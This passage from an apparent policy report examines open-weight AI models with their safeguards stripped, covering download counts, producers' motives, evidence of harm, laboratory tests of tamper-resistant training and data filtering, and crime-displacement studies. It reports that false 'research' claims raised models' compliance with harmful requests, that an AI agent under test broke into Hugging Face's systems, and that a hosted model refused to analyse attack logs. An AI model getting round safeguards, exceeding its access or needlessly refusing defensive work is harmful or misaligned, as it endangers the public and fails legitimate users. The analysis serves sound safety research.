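Lin and colleagues used the most elaborate method, mapping how 17,104 models descended from other models and from training datasets. A second AI system then used the models already known to have or lack safeguards to infer which of the rest lacked them. For instance, a model probably had no safeguards if its parent had none and its training data consisted of harmful material. This method can find stripped models even when their names don't indicate that safeguards were removed. The researchers ran 84 of the models they had identified, and all were uncensored.

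But "uncensored" in their study means lacking safeguards for any reason, so the list includes well-known models such as Mistral 7B and GPT-J, which their developers released without much protection. The average of 15,461 downloads per model implies about 179 million in total, and the ten most popular models, nearly all of them ordinary releases of this kind, account for almost half. The total is therefore a poor measure of demand for models whose safeguards were removed, because it mostly counts people who wanted an ordinary model.

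Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads, about as many as a single popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had received at the time. Even this total doesn't show how many people used the models, because Hugging Face does not publish downloads per user and 837 of the repositories had no download data. Someone who runs a model on a fresh rented computer each day may download it each time, while one download by a company that runs a chatbot may serve thousands of customers.

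The totals are closer without the compressed copies. Lin and colleagues have about 2,950 models, Sokhansanj has about 4,000 after subtracting the most common compressed format, and 10a Labs has about 4,000 originals and blends. The counts use different dates and definitions, so some of that agreement must be luck, but a few thousand separately altered text models seems a fair estimate.

Most models labeled uncensored do comply with most harmful requests. Sokhansanj put 50 harmful requests to 20 modified models, which complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified ones. (10a Labs quotes 74.1% for the modified models, from an earlier version of the article.) Lin and colleagues used different requests and a looser test that checked only for phrases of refusal, and found 69% for modified models and 23% for unmodified ones. Modified models therefore still refuse a fair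 number of requests, and some unmodified models were never very strict. One unmodified DeepSeek model in Sokhansanj's test complied with 39%.

### What people say they want

None of the three research teams interviewed or surveyed producers. The evidence about motives comes from producers' own descriptions, a few press interviews and some anecdotes. People with respectable reasons are more likely to talk, so criminal motives are probably under-represented.

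Lin and colleagues searched the descriptions of their 11,598 models for words that indicate a purpose. General uncensored use was the most common, at 44%, followed by sexual role-play at 30%. Sexual storytelling accounted for 20%, and only 4% advertised offensive cybersecurity. A model can have several purposes, and each copy of a popular model adds to the count, but fiction and sex are a large part of the demand.

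About 12% of the models advertised professional tasks such as programming, security work or medical advice. Lin and colleagues note that questions in these fields are more likely to be refused, even when the person asking has a good reason. Hugging Face had this problem in 2026, after an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to *when guardrails go wrong*, Hugging Face asked a commercially hosted model to analyse the attack logs, and the model refused. An open model with fewer restrictions helped instead. A defender in that position has no particular interest in removing safeguards, so a model with fewer needless refusals would do just as well as a stripped one.

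Privacy is a common reason for using open-weight models. Lee (2026) writes in *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models* that people cannot trust OpenAI or Anthropic with their data. Lee used a model labelled "uncensored" to research tools for studying a leaked dataset about US government employees. But privacy alone is no reason to remove a model's safeguards, because a model with its safeguards intact is just as private when it runs on the same computer. A journalist or researcher who works with leaked documents may want both privacy and a model without safeguards, because the material is sensitive and a cautious model may refuse to work with it.

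The developer of the late-2025 tool acts on principle. In Michigan Public's report, the developer objects that a handful of companies decide what is acceptable, creating a "stifling intellectual climate", and argues that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would make their power permanent. The developer sees criminal use as a consequence of AI models being tools, and is preparing ways to keep the tool available if platforms start deleting stripped models. This is an example of the decision rule's negative moral cost, because a measure meant to make removing safeguards harder would give this person another reason to continue.

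Other people remove safeguards for money. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes a Californian start-up that advertises AI that "doesn't say no". At the end of August 2026, the start-up launched a version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed. The Chinese developer Z.ai had released the original that month. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites built on uncensored models, and about 70% of them charged for access. One erotic role-play service had over 14,000 active users and sold memberships for $19.99 to $99.99 a month. Businesses like these have a name, a payment processor and something to lose, so legal penalties are more likely to influence them than to influence anonymous hobbyists.

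Redistributors may have even milder motives. The largest one fulfils requests, about 3,000 so far judging by its public discussions, and the student with 26,000 conversions seems to process any available model. Some might stop handling stripped models if asked, though nobody has reported asking them.

A few people openly state harmful aims. The NPR report mentions someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. It also mentions a member of a cybercrime forum who recommended the removal tool to another member planning scam calls. Neither story includes evidence that an attack or a fraud followed.

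### What is known about harm

Applications are one step closer to harm than models, because somebody built them for a purpose. 10a Labs started with 44,705 GitHub repositories and identified 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to a stripped model. The largest groups were general chatbots (37%), cybersecurity tools (16%) and document-processing programs (16%). Of the 1,643 applications, 411 (25%) were classified as explicitly malicious and 75% as ambiguous, meaning that they could serve legitimate or harmful ends, but the classification had no category for harmless applications.

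Lin and colleagues found a much lower share of malicious applications. Two security professionals spent seven days reading GitHub repositories and found 229 applications that used uncensored models. They judged most of them benign and 14, or 6%, to be built for malicious services, all of which involved sexual role-play or storytelling. At that rate, 10a Labs would have counted about 100 malicious applications instead of 411.

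Part of the gap may be real, since 10a Labs' data are more recent and its search terms were different. Its definition is also broad, covering hacking, fraud and malware, but also any content that specifically exploits the absence of safeguards. Of its applications, 257 were cybersecurity tools, and a program for testing a company's defences can look much like one for attacking the company. Human reviewers make mistakes here too, but Lin and colleagues at least measured how often theirs agreed, and the agreement was high. The 25% is best treated as an unverified estimate until somebody checks a sample by hand.

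Criminals show some interest in uncensored models. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 listings that mentioned them. About 20 promoted applications for purposes such as writing malicious code. In the rest, experienced members explained how to build a cheap alternative to paid criminal chatbots. Thirty-two is a small number for forums of this size, although sellers often hide which model they use.

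Evidence on terrorism comes mainly from the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, which published its first results in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). In this pilot, it put almost 2,500 requests based on real terrorist activity to 27 models, two of which had been stripped of their safeguards. About a third of all responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

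Many intact models also did badly. Average compliance across the pilot rose from 17% to 42% when the same request came with a claim that it was for research. An attacker who lies can therefore get a good deal of help from an intact model, and the harm that stripping adds is limited to the extra help a stripped model gives. The pilot used single questions in English, with no second attempt after a refusal. Real attackers would keep trying, which would probably narrow the gap further. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports a larger round of tests in October, in which 60% of more than 130 systems failed.

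Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a tracker of real incidents, which by July 2026 contained more than 30 public cases of terrorism, extremism or mass violence in which AI gave practical assistance. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. In its statement, the organisation does not identify any of those tools as a stripped model. One of the deadliest cases was the November 2025 bombing near Delhi's Red Fort. According to McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, the group responsible had researched bomb-making with ChatGPT, a closed product with its safeguards in place.

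The 70 deaths do not measure what AI caused, either. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, lists three incidents from 2025 in which attackers used generative AI, in Las Vegas, New York and Pirkkala, Finland, and concludes that AI's specific effect is difficult to determine in each. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack as something that has not yet happened.

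Stripped models may be involved in harm more often than is publicly known, because a model on someone's own computer leaves no logs with any company. Investigators would find it only if they seized the machine and recognised what was on it. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that stripped text models have done little damage so far.

Sokhansanj and Lin et al. both left image generators out of their counts, although the evidence of harm is much stronger for these models because people have used them to make synthetic child sexual abuse material.

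## Laboratory tests of models built to resist removal

When removing safeguards became easier in late 2025, producers published more stripped models. Developers can counter this by building models whose safeguards are harder to remove. Data filtering keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. Tamper-resistant training and unlearning are used on models that have already learned it, and try to make their refusals, or the removal of that knowledge, hard to reverse.

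Researchers test these methods by training a protected model further to undo the protection, then recording how much training it took and how capable the model still is. These durability tests allow cleaner comparisons than counts of repositories do, because researchers can train two models that differ only in the protection. But the tests can't show whether a real producer would make the effort to remove the protection.

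### What each method does to a model

A language model learns by predicting text. In pretraining, the long first stage, a program feeds the model billions of words and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. Each adjustment is called a step. Researchers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words that average about three-quarters of an English word.

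Data filtering happens before pretraining. The developer chooses a topic to leave out, such as the biology of engineered viruses, and a program that needs little computing power searches every document for suspicious terms. A small AI model then reads the flagged documents and selects which to discard. The main model trains on the rest, so the discarded documents never affect its weights.

Unlearning starts with a finished model and two collections of text, one on the topic to remove and one on subjects worth keeping. One common method uses a short extra round of training to scramble the model's internal activity on the first collection while keeping it about the same on the second.

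Tamper-resistant training adds a simulated attacker. The program makes a trial change to the weights, measures how far the safeguard weakens, and then adjusts the real weights so that the same change would do less damage. It repeats this cycle many times. According to a 2026 survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, this could help because some ordinary unlearning leaves a model in a state where a small change to the weights brings the removed knowledge back. Training against simulated changes aims for a more stable state, where bringing it back takes a larger change.

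### Experiments with filtering

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive test of filtering. The researchers trained several models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens, using different filters on the training data. The strictest filter discarded 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A gentler filter, with a second check on flagged documents, used less than 1% as much computing power as training did.

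The researchers measured knowledge with questions about harmless biology that overlaps with weapons research. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a second version in which the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. The researchers found no loss on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

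The researchers then trained the models further on threat-related biology, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, and withstood more than ten times as much training as the best methods applied after pretraining. Training on harmless encyclopedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid the main rival method. Filtering may therefore protect against accidental loss of safeguards as well as deliberate removal.

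The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, or very roughly a hundred dollars' worth of rented computing. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run thousands more for little extra. They expect suitable training text to be harder to get than computing. The dataset they used had cost its makers over $200,000, including the test questions, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. It is unknown how good an attacker's dataset would have to be.

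A filter that discards whole documents also discards harmless text. It may drop an entire article about growing vegetables because of one sentence about food poisoning. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the offending words. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. In medicine, the largest model was only as good as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

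The largest word-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and slightly below normal on biology, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Restoring its medical ability took 13 times as much text as restoring that of a model that had gone through unlearning, while a document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much as the unlearned model.

Rathi and Radford also taught their models to refuse medical questions. The word-filtered model learned this better than an unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A developer who filters whole documents could therefore end up with a model that needlessly refuses more requests, which gives people a reason to remove its safeguards.

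In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used the discarded documents during pretraining. Every 50 steps, their program took a batch of this medical text and adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting it. They compared this suppression with other methods by measuring how much medical text a model needed before it could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives their results for models with about a billion weights. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the right answer, so a bigger increase means more damage.

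| Method | Medical text needed to catch up (tokens) | Compared with document filtering | Increase in loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 100,000 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 150,000 | 1.5 times | 1.13 |
| Word-level filtering | 230,000 | 2.2 times | 1.01 |
| Document filtering plus suppression | 2,090,000 | 20 times | 0.59 |

Suppression was far more effective than the other additions and did less damage to the models' biology skills. Its advantage over plain filtering grew with model size, from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. Suppression would be very valuable if that trend continued in models hundreds of times larger, but four model sizes are weak evidence that it would.

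Figures from Rathi and Radford's original study imply that word-level filtering had a nearly ninefold advantage over document filtering, but Glarou and Jaggi found an advantage of about twofold. Their largest model was smaller and their filter settings differed, which may explain some of the gap. Still, each team got the best result for the method it was proposing.

A hundred thousand tokens is only about the length of a short novel, and two million is about 20 novels, whereas O'Brien's filtered models withstood 300 million tokens. The main reason for the gap is probably that the tests measured recovery differently. A model can quickly pick up the vocabulary and style of medical articles, and that alone improves its predictions, but it needs more than that to answer factual questions correctly. In Glarou and Jaggi's longer runs, the suppressed models were still worse at medical questions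 than the plainly filtered ones, well after their predictions of medical text had caught up. A model that withstood 300 million tokens in one test may therefore be about as well protected as one that gave way after 100,000 in another, so a durability figure means little unless the test is also known.

The cause of the 300 million result is also disputed. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that filtering may explain little or none of the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured. If so, a developer cannot assume that a model is durable just because its training data were filtered. Filtering would still help against people who only remove the refusals, because the model would lack the filtered knowledge at release.

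### Experiments with finished models

Methods applied to a finished model need less compute because the developer doesn't have to repeat pretraining, but they have held up worse. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning techniques tend to obscure hazardous knowledge but leave it in the weights. Even harmless training on unrelated tasks can bring it back, according to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), so someone can undo unlearning by accident. Papers that propose tamper-resistant methods often report that the methods survive thousands of steps of further training, but according to Casper and colleagues, outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most.

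Results vary partly because each team chooses its own attacks, models and scoring. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common benchmark to fix this. The team ran the same tests on 21 open-weight models and searched for the settings that did the most damage to each one. An attack counted as a success only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that rule, an attack could look successful even if it left a model that agreed to everything but was too damaged to help anyone.

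The testers removed the safeguards from every model, including five with published defences. Most of the models had at most 8 billion weights, but a few trials with models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results. One defended model had lost more than half of its general knowledge score before anyone attacked it, although some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format. Few developers would accept such a loss, and users who noticed it would probably choose another model.

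When Hossain and colleagues tuned two of the defences against a deliberately weakened attack, the defences reduced the damage in several cases and prevented most of it in one case. Full-strength attacks still got through. A defence like this might stop someone with little time or patience.

The benchmark covers refusals and leaves out filtering, so its poor results don't extend to models that never learned the dangerous material.

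### What filtering can and cannot keep out

Filtering works better on facts that appear in a small share of documents than on general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and found them not consistently harder to alter than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect that a model can pick up rudeness or willingness to help with a crime almost anywhere, because neither needs specialised knowledge. Filtering would therefore make little difference to someone who wants a model to write insults or sexual fiction.

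Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering but not for some niche subjects. They cite one study in which filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. They also point out that offensive hacking overlaps heavily with defensive security. A filter strict enough to keep a model from learning to break into networks might also keep it from learning to protect them.

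Filtered models can still use documents that a user supplies, and O'Brien's did well when the team gave them a passage containing the answer to each question. Someone who has already found the right document needs less help from the model, which makes this weakness less serious, but it matters more if the document is hard to understand and the model can explain it.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, filtered cyberattack material out of the training data for one of the most capable open-weight models. In the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material included and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

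The cuts lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of what it would otherwise have gained over its predecessor, K3. Without removing any safeguards, anyone who downloads the model can still use it to solve more than twice as many of these tasks as K3 could.

Moonshot compared two models that nobody had tampered with, so the result measures lost ability. To measure resistance, a tester would have to train the released model further on hacking material and record how much time and material it took to get from 81% back to 90.5%. The 81% alone doesn't show how hard that would be. The cuts would hardly matter to a skilled producer if an afternoon was enough, but they would be a serious obstacle if it took months and material that few people have.

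There is some reason to expect weak resistance. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. The cuts therefore couldn't remove what the base had already learned about hacking, and O'Brien's results for models filtered from the beginning don't apply.

According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would raise the upper limit of hacking ability. By its own figures it succeeded, because an open model from its competitor DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have scored well above that. But a criminal put off by the cuts could use DeepSeek's model instead.

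Testers from the UK and US governments found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattack tasks, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Its refusals therefore added little protection, at least in this field, and someone who wanted to use K3 for cyberattacks had little reason to look for a version with the safeguards removed.

### What removal is worth to a misuser

The effort of removing safeguards has to be weighed against what a misuser gains by it. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define the "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They measured it on biochemical and cyber tasks in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. The gap was wider in larger models.

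The likely reason is that a small model has little dangerous knowledge, so removing its refusals exposes little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that intact models of any size give useful answers to 5% of dangerous questions. Without refusals, a small model might answer 10% usefully and a large one 60%. Removal then gains a misuser 5 percentage points with the small model and 55 with the large one. Filtering could cut the 60% to, say, 25%. Tamper-resistant training would leave it at 60% but make the refusals harder to remove. As models improve, misusers gain more by removing refusals, so the effort that deters them today may not deter them next year.

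Tests on fraud gave different results. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, worked with police and policy experts at the UK AI Security Institute to write realistic series of requests about romance scams, identity theft and impersonation of company bosses. They ran 20,088 evaluations on 14 models, two of which had had their safeguards removed. An AI grader scored each answer on separate scales of 1 to 6 for how ready it was to use and how much information it gave beyond an ordinary web search.

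Material ready for immediate use appeared in 22.5% of the stripped models' answers, compared with 5.6% across all the models. The gap was much smaller for information, where 10.7% of the stripped models' answers scored 4 or more, compared with 7.5% overall. The stripped models were far more likely to agree to write a scam message, but they had little information that the others lacked. An intact model, Mistral Medium, had the highest predicted score for information.

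The 22.5% and 5.6% figures don't strictly measure a safety gap, because the study did not compare each stripped model with its own original. More than half of the set-ups tested were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the newest of them was the strictest model in the study. This lowers the overall average and makes removal look more valuable than it might with another mix of models. But the stripped models had only about 8 and 24 billion weights, and a larger one would probably have contained more knowledge.

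Lying to the models also worked, as it did in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot. Hiding the criminal purpose behind an innocent explanation raised scores for ready-to-use material by 0.86 points on average. The study used fixed requests and only simple tricks, so a persistent fraudster would probably get better results from both types of model.

Removing safeguards mostly saves a fraudster the trouble of lying or rewriting, but for biological or advanced cyber misuse it could release knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. Filtering also has its best results against these last two kinds of misuse.

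### Why one skilled producer matters

Defences that survive only weak attacks can still discourage casual users from removing safeguards themselves. But according to the copying calculation, one skilled person who removes the safeguards can supply copies of the modified model to all of those users.

Most of the work of removing safeguards is learning how to alter a model and getting the equipment, and an experienced producer has already done both. For such a producer, making removal take ten times as many steps adds some computing time and perhaps a day's wait.

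Filtering limits what removing refusals can achieve, which step counts don't measure. The tool from late 2025 removes refusals, but it cannot supply facts that the model never learned. Applied to a well-filtered model, it would produce one that no longer refuses to discuss engineered viruses but has little information about them. Restoring that knowledge would take someone who wants to do it and has the right text. Most advertised uses of stripped models are general chat, fiction and sex, and people who produce models for those uses have no reason to collect papers on dangerous biology.

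Filtering therefore hinders dangerous users more than harmless ones. A novelist gets an unrestricted writing assistant, but a terrorist still has to find a producer who is also interested in weapons. Such producers are probably rare, although a terrorist would need only one.

The separation is weaker for hacking. Many people want a model that is good at finding software flaws, often for defensive work, and training material is easy to find. A producer that restored hacking skills for legitimate customers could also end up supplying criminals.

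### Testing before release

Developers cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so they need to find weaknesses beforehand. In a staged release, a developer first offers the model through its own app or programming interface and publishes the weights later. Casper and colleagues recommend this because the developer can watch for unexpected uses, then change the safeguards or the release plan. Moonshot used a short staged release for K3.1 Pro, offering it through its apps and programming interface from 23 October, with the weights due by 4 November.

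Twelve days of hosted use is enough to notice glaring faults, but not much else. A longer wait still wouldn't show how easily the safeguards can be removed, because customers who use a hosted model can't alter its weights. The developer would learn how people try to misuse the intact model.

To find out how well a model resists the removal of its safeguards, the developer has to attack it deliberately. The UK AI Security Institute recommends giving auditors full access before release so that they can measure the worst a model could do after an attacker trains it further. Its researchers rate these audits and careful selection of training data as two of the most important techniques for open-weight models. An audit can also support a decision to keep the weights private, which is the only measure here that a skilled attacker cannot undo by altering the model.

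The institute has published an example checklist of questions for developers to answer when they release open weights, and calls for open reporting. Casper and colleagues likewise want developers to be open about their methods and test results as well as their weights. They say the documents released with models often leave out how much data the developer filtered. A useful report on removing safeguards wouldn't need to explain how the testers did it, but would state how much time, money and specialised text they needed, how much ordinary ability the model kept, and how dangerous it was afterwards.

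Publishing such results carries a risk, because producers can use a ranking of models by durability to see which are easiest to strip. The risk is probably small, since producers already try popular models soon after release and would usually find the weak safeguards even without a report. Businesses choosing a model, hosting platforms and regulators, by contrast, lack this information.

A more serious problem with self-testing is that a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to stop testing once the result looks good, and can choose an endpoint that makes the model look more resistant, as the gap between 100,000 and 300 million tokens illustrates. Shared benchmarks and outside testers would make this harder. Even an honest result can only show that the attacks tried so far failed or required substantial resources, so the developer should date the report and repeat the tests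 when attacks improve. By then the weights will be public, so a bad result can only influence the next model.

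## Field studies of products made harder to misuse or tamper with

Laboratory tests measure how much work it takes to remove a model's safeguards, but not what people do when that work increases. They may give up, persist, or switch to a model whose safeguards are easier to remove. Makers of cars, painkillers, industrial machines and diesel trucks have tried to make their products harder to misuse, and some of the evidence on the results is very good. None of it concerns AI, so its value here depends on how closely each product resembles a downloadable file.

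### Whether offenders go elsewhere

Measures that protect some targets can move crime to others or reduce it there too. The standard objection to such measures is that they only move the problem, which is called displacement. For example, a thief who meets a better lock tries the next car. Criminologists call the opposite effect diffusion of benefits, meaning a fall in offences beyond the places or targets that a measure covered. Burglars who hear that some houses on an estate have new alarms, for instance, may avoid the whole estate because they don't know which houses those are.

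Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, looked for displacement and diffusion in 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. Many evaluations covered several areas or types of offence, so there were 574 observations in total. Displacement appeared in 26% of these and diffusion in 27%.

Displacement is therefore far from inevitable, but despite the near tie overall, the results differ greatly between types. The breakdown below comes from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*.

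| What might change | Observations | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Two-thirds of all the diffusion was between places. In the other four rows combined, displacement appeared in 28% of observations and diffusion in 17%. The rows for target and method are the most relevant to AI, because a producer who gives up on one AI model picks another model or another technique. In both rows, displacement was more common than diffusion, but it appeared in no more than a third of observations.

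These percentages rest on a fairly loose test. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers read each evaluation and recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, so an area with three extra burglaries counts the same as one with three hundred. Many evaluations had designs too weak to show whether either had occurred, and a few gave no data to support what they reported. Most also provided no way to compare the offences displaced with the offences prevented.

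CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, found much higher rates in a review of studies published up to March 2021. Of the 69 studies that looked for displacement, 38 (55%) found some, and of the 33 that looked for diffusion, 30 (91%) found some. Much of the difference is probably because CREST counted studies, while Guerette and Bowers counted the separate observations within them. If a study checked five neighbourhoods and found displacement in one, CREST would count one positive study, and Guerette and Bowers would count one positive observation out of five. Researchers may also be more likely to write about diffusion when they have already noticed some, so the 91% is probably too high.

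CREST found very little evidence on displacement to other targets or methods. In one study, a scheme for marking household property led burglars to turn to businesses. In another, tighter security at the port of Rotterdam brought in a new kind of offender, port employees involved in cocaine trafficking, whom a count of break-ins at the fence would have missed.

Most evaluators look for displacement close to the original problem, where it is easiest to see. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's guide warns that offenders may move to a district where records are unavailable, or switch to offences that victims rarely report. The true rate of displacement may therefore be higher than the studies suggest. Safeguard removal is an extreme case, because producers who stop publishing modified models but keep making them privately are not counted at all.

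According to the same guide, displacement depends on offenders' motivation, their other skills and the opportunities within reach. A casual shoplifter won't cross town to steal an occasional item, but someone with a drug addiction or an income to protect will probably find another way. Producers of stripped models vary similarly. The many who have published only one model might well give up if the work became harder, while the 22 accounts responsible for 31% of the originals would be more likely to switch to another model.

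Distance also limits displacement in a city, because thieves prefer streets they know, but not on a hosting platform, where every model is equally easy to reach. Some producers could still be reluctant to switch models because they are used to a particular technique, but this is less likely now that a single tool works on dozens of model families.

### Calculating the net effect

To work out a measure's overall effect, an evaluator needs crime counts from before and after its introduction for three areas: the treated area, a ring around it where displaced offences would probably occur, and a similar area further away that indicates what would have happened without the measure.

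| Area | Before | After | Expected without the measure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 200 | 120 | 180 | 60 fewer |
| Ring | 100 | 105 | 90 | 15 more |
| Comparison | 1,000 | 900 | – | – |

Crime in the comparison area fell by 10%, so the evaluator expects the same fall in the treated area and the ring. The measure prevented 60 offences in the treated area and displaced 15 to the ring, for a net gain of 45. Dividing the ring's result by the treated area's gives a displacement quotient of −15/60, or −0.25, so displacement offset a quarter of the gain. A positive quotient indicates diffusion. A quotient below −1 means the measure caused more offences than it prevented.

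Only 13 of the 102 evaluations had enough data for Guerette and Bowers to do this kind of calculation. When offences moved to the ring, the loss was smaller on average than the gain, so the measures were still worthwhile. The sample is small, though, and evaluators who collect data this carefully may also work with better-run projects.

*Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) pooled 16 studies of policing aimed at particular places. For each treated area and each ring, the researchers calculated a ratio that is above 1 if crime fell relative to a comparison area. In the example above, the ratio is (200 × 900) / (120 × 1,000) = 1.5 for the treated area and (100 × 900) / (105 × 1,000) = 0.86 for the ring. The researchers made their test stricter by doubling the standard error, because crime counts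 for places fluctuate more than the usual formula assumes.

Crime fell significantly in the treated areas. The change in the surrounding rings was not significant, but it was in the direction of diffusion, meaning that the benefit spread beyond the treated areas. Studies of larger areas, up to whole cities, also show no significant displacement or diffusion.

Few of the studies behind these reviews were randomised trials. More often, police or councils chose which areas to treat, and they tend to choose places where crime is unusually high and might have fallen anyway. Even a randomised trial can randomise only the treated areas, because their locations determine where the surrounding rings are.

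The ring around an AI model is also hard to define. It would have to include rival open-weight models, older stripped models and intact models that answer when a user lies to them. An evaluator who counted only stripped versions of the protected model would report a success even if every producer had switched to a rival model.

### Engine immobilisers

The electronic engine immobiliser, which stops a car from starting unless the right key is present, is one of the best-documented successes. In November 1995 the European Union adopted a rule that made immobilisers compulsory in all new cars from October 1998. The share of new Dutch cars with one rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998.

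Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, treated this rule as a natural experiment, a change that sorts people or things into groups almost as a randomised trial would. Whether a car had the device depended on its date of manufacture and hardly at all on its risk of theft. The researchers compared theft rates for 24 car models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008, adjusting for the car's age, its model and the general trend in theft. Each of the 3,597 observations covered cars of one model and age in one year.

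Having an engine immobiliser as standard reduced a car's risk of theft by 72%. Thefts of older cars without one rose by 26% once protected cars were on sale, though this estimate was imprecise. The researchers subtracted the second figure from the first to get a net reduction of 46%. They saw no sign that thieves had switched to motorcycles, because motorcycle theft fell throughout the period. The published version of the study, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), puts the net reduction at 40%. It calculates that preventing one theft costs €1,700, because 34 cars need the device at €50 each.

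Subtracting the percentages gives only a rough guide to the change in total thefts, because they apply to different groups of cars. The total depends heavily on how many cars have the device. If half of all cars had it and every car had started with the same risk, a 72% fall among protected cars and a 26% rise among the rest would reduce total thefts by 23%. If nine cars in ten had it, the reduction would be about 62%.

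Farrell (2025), in *The great American car crime decline*, considers the Dutch estimate too low, partly because the study measured displacement while many unprotected cars were still on the road. Displacement should shrink as those cars are scrapped. The study also left out luxury and sports cars, which thieves particularly liked and which tended to get the device early.

Farrell's own evidence comes from General Motors (GM), which began fitting an immobiliser to some of its most frequently stolen American models in 1986. Between 1983–88 and 1992–95, annual thefts of new cars in the protected group fell from 9.5 to 2.1 per thousand built. In a group of similar cars without the device, the rate barely changed, from 4.5 to 4.3. The data cover 141,385 thefts. GM chose which models to protect rather than selecting them at random, and any thieves who switched to the comparison cars would have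 exaggerated the device's effect. But thefts of the comparison cars didn't rise overall, so displacement to those cars can't explain much of the difference.

As GM and then Ford protected their riskiest cars, theft rates for Chryslers and Hondas rose, which Farrell attributes partly to thieves switching makes. Chrysler and Honda later improved their security, and their theft rates fell too.

Other countries had similar results. Farrell cites a review by Brown in which 15 of 16 studies found that immobilisers had reduced theft, with displacement smaller than the gains. However, the Australian study behind the "effective" rating in CrimeSolutions' *Engine Immobilizers Australia* did not check whether thieves moved to unprotected cars. Farrell goes further than most and credits the immobiliser with the whole American decline in car theft since 1990. The timing fits, but a comparison between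 car models can't rule out other causes of a national trend.

Car security measures also become less effective over time. Better ignition locks reduced American car thefts by about a third in the 1970s, until thieves learned to break them. Marking car parts with identification numbers reduced thefts of some new cars by up to 20%, but the effect had disappeared by the time the cars were two years old. The European immobilisers stayed effective longer. Thieves needed about ten years to find a way to disable them, and disabling them required technical knowledge that casual thieves lacked.

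Carmakers could respond by putting a better device in the next model while the older cars gradually disappeared. AI developers can also improve their next model, and although earlier ones don't wear out, they may become outdated sooner than cars do.

### A theft method that spread through videos

In the United States, only 26% of Hyundai and Kia's 2015 vehicle lines had an immobiliser as standard, compared with 96% for other manufacturers. Even so, the two makes' theft rates were close to average before 2020. Then people began sharing videos on social media showing how to steal the cars, and in the second half of 2023 theft claims for the two makes were more than 11 times as frequent as in early 2020, according to IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles*.

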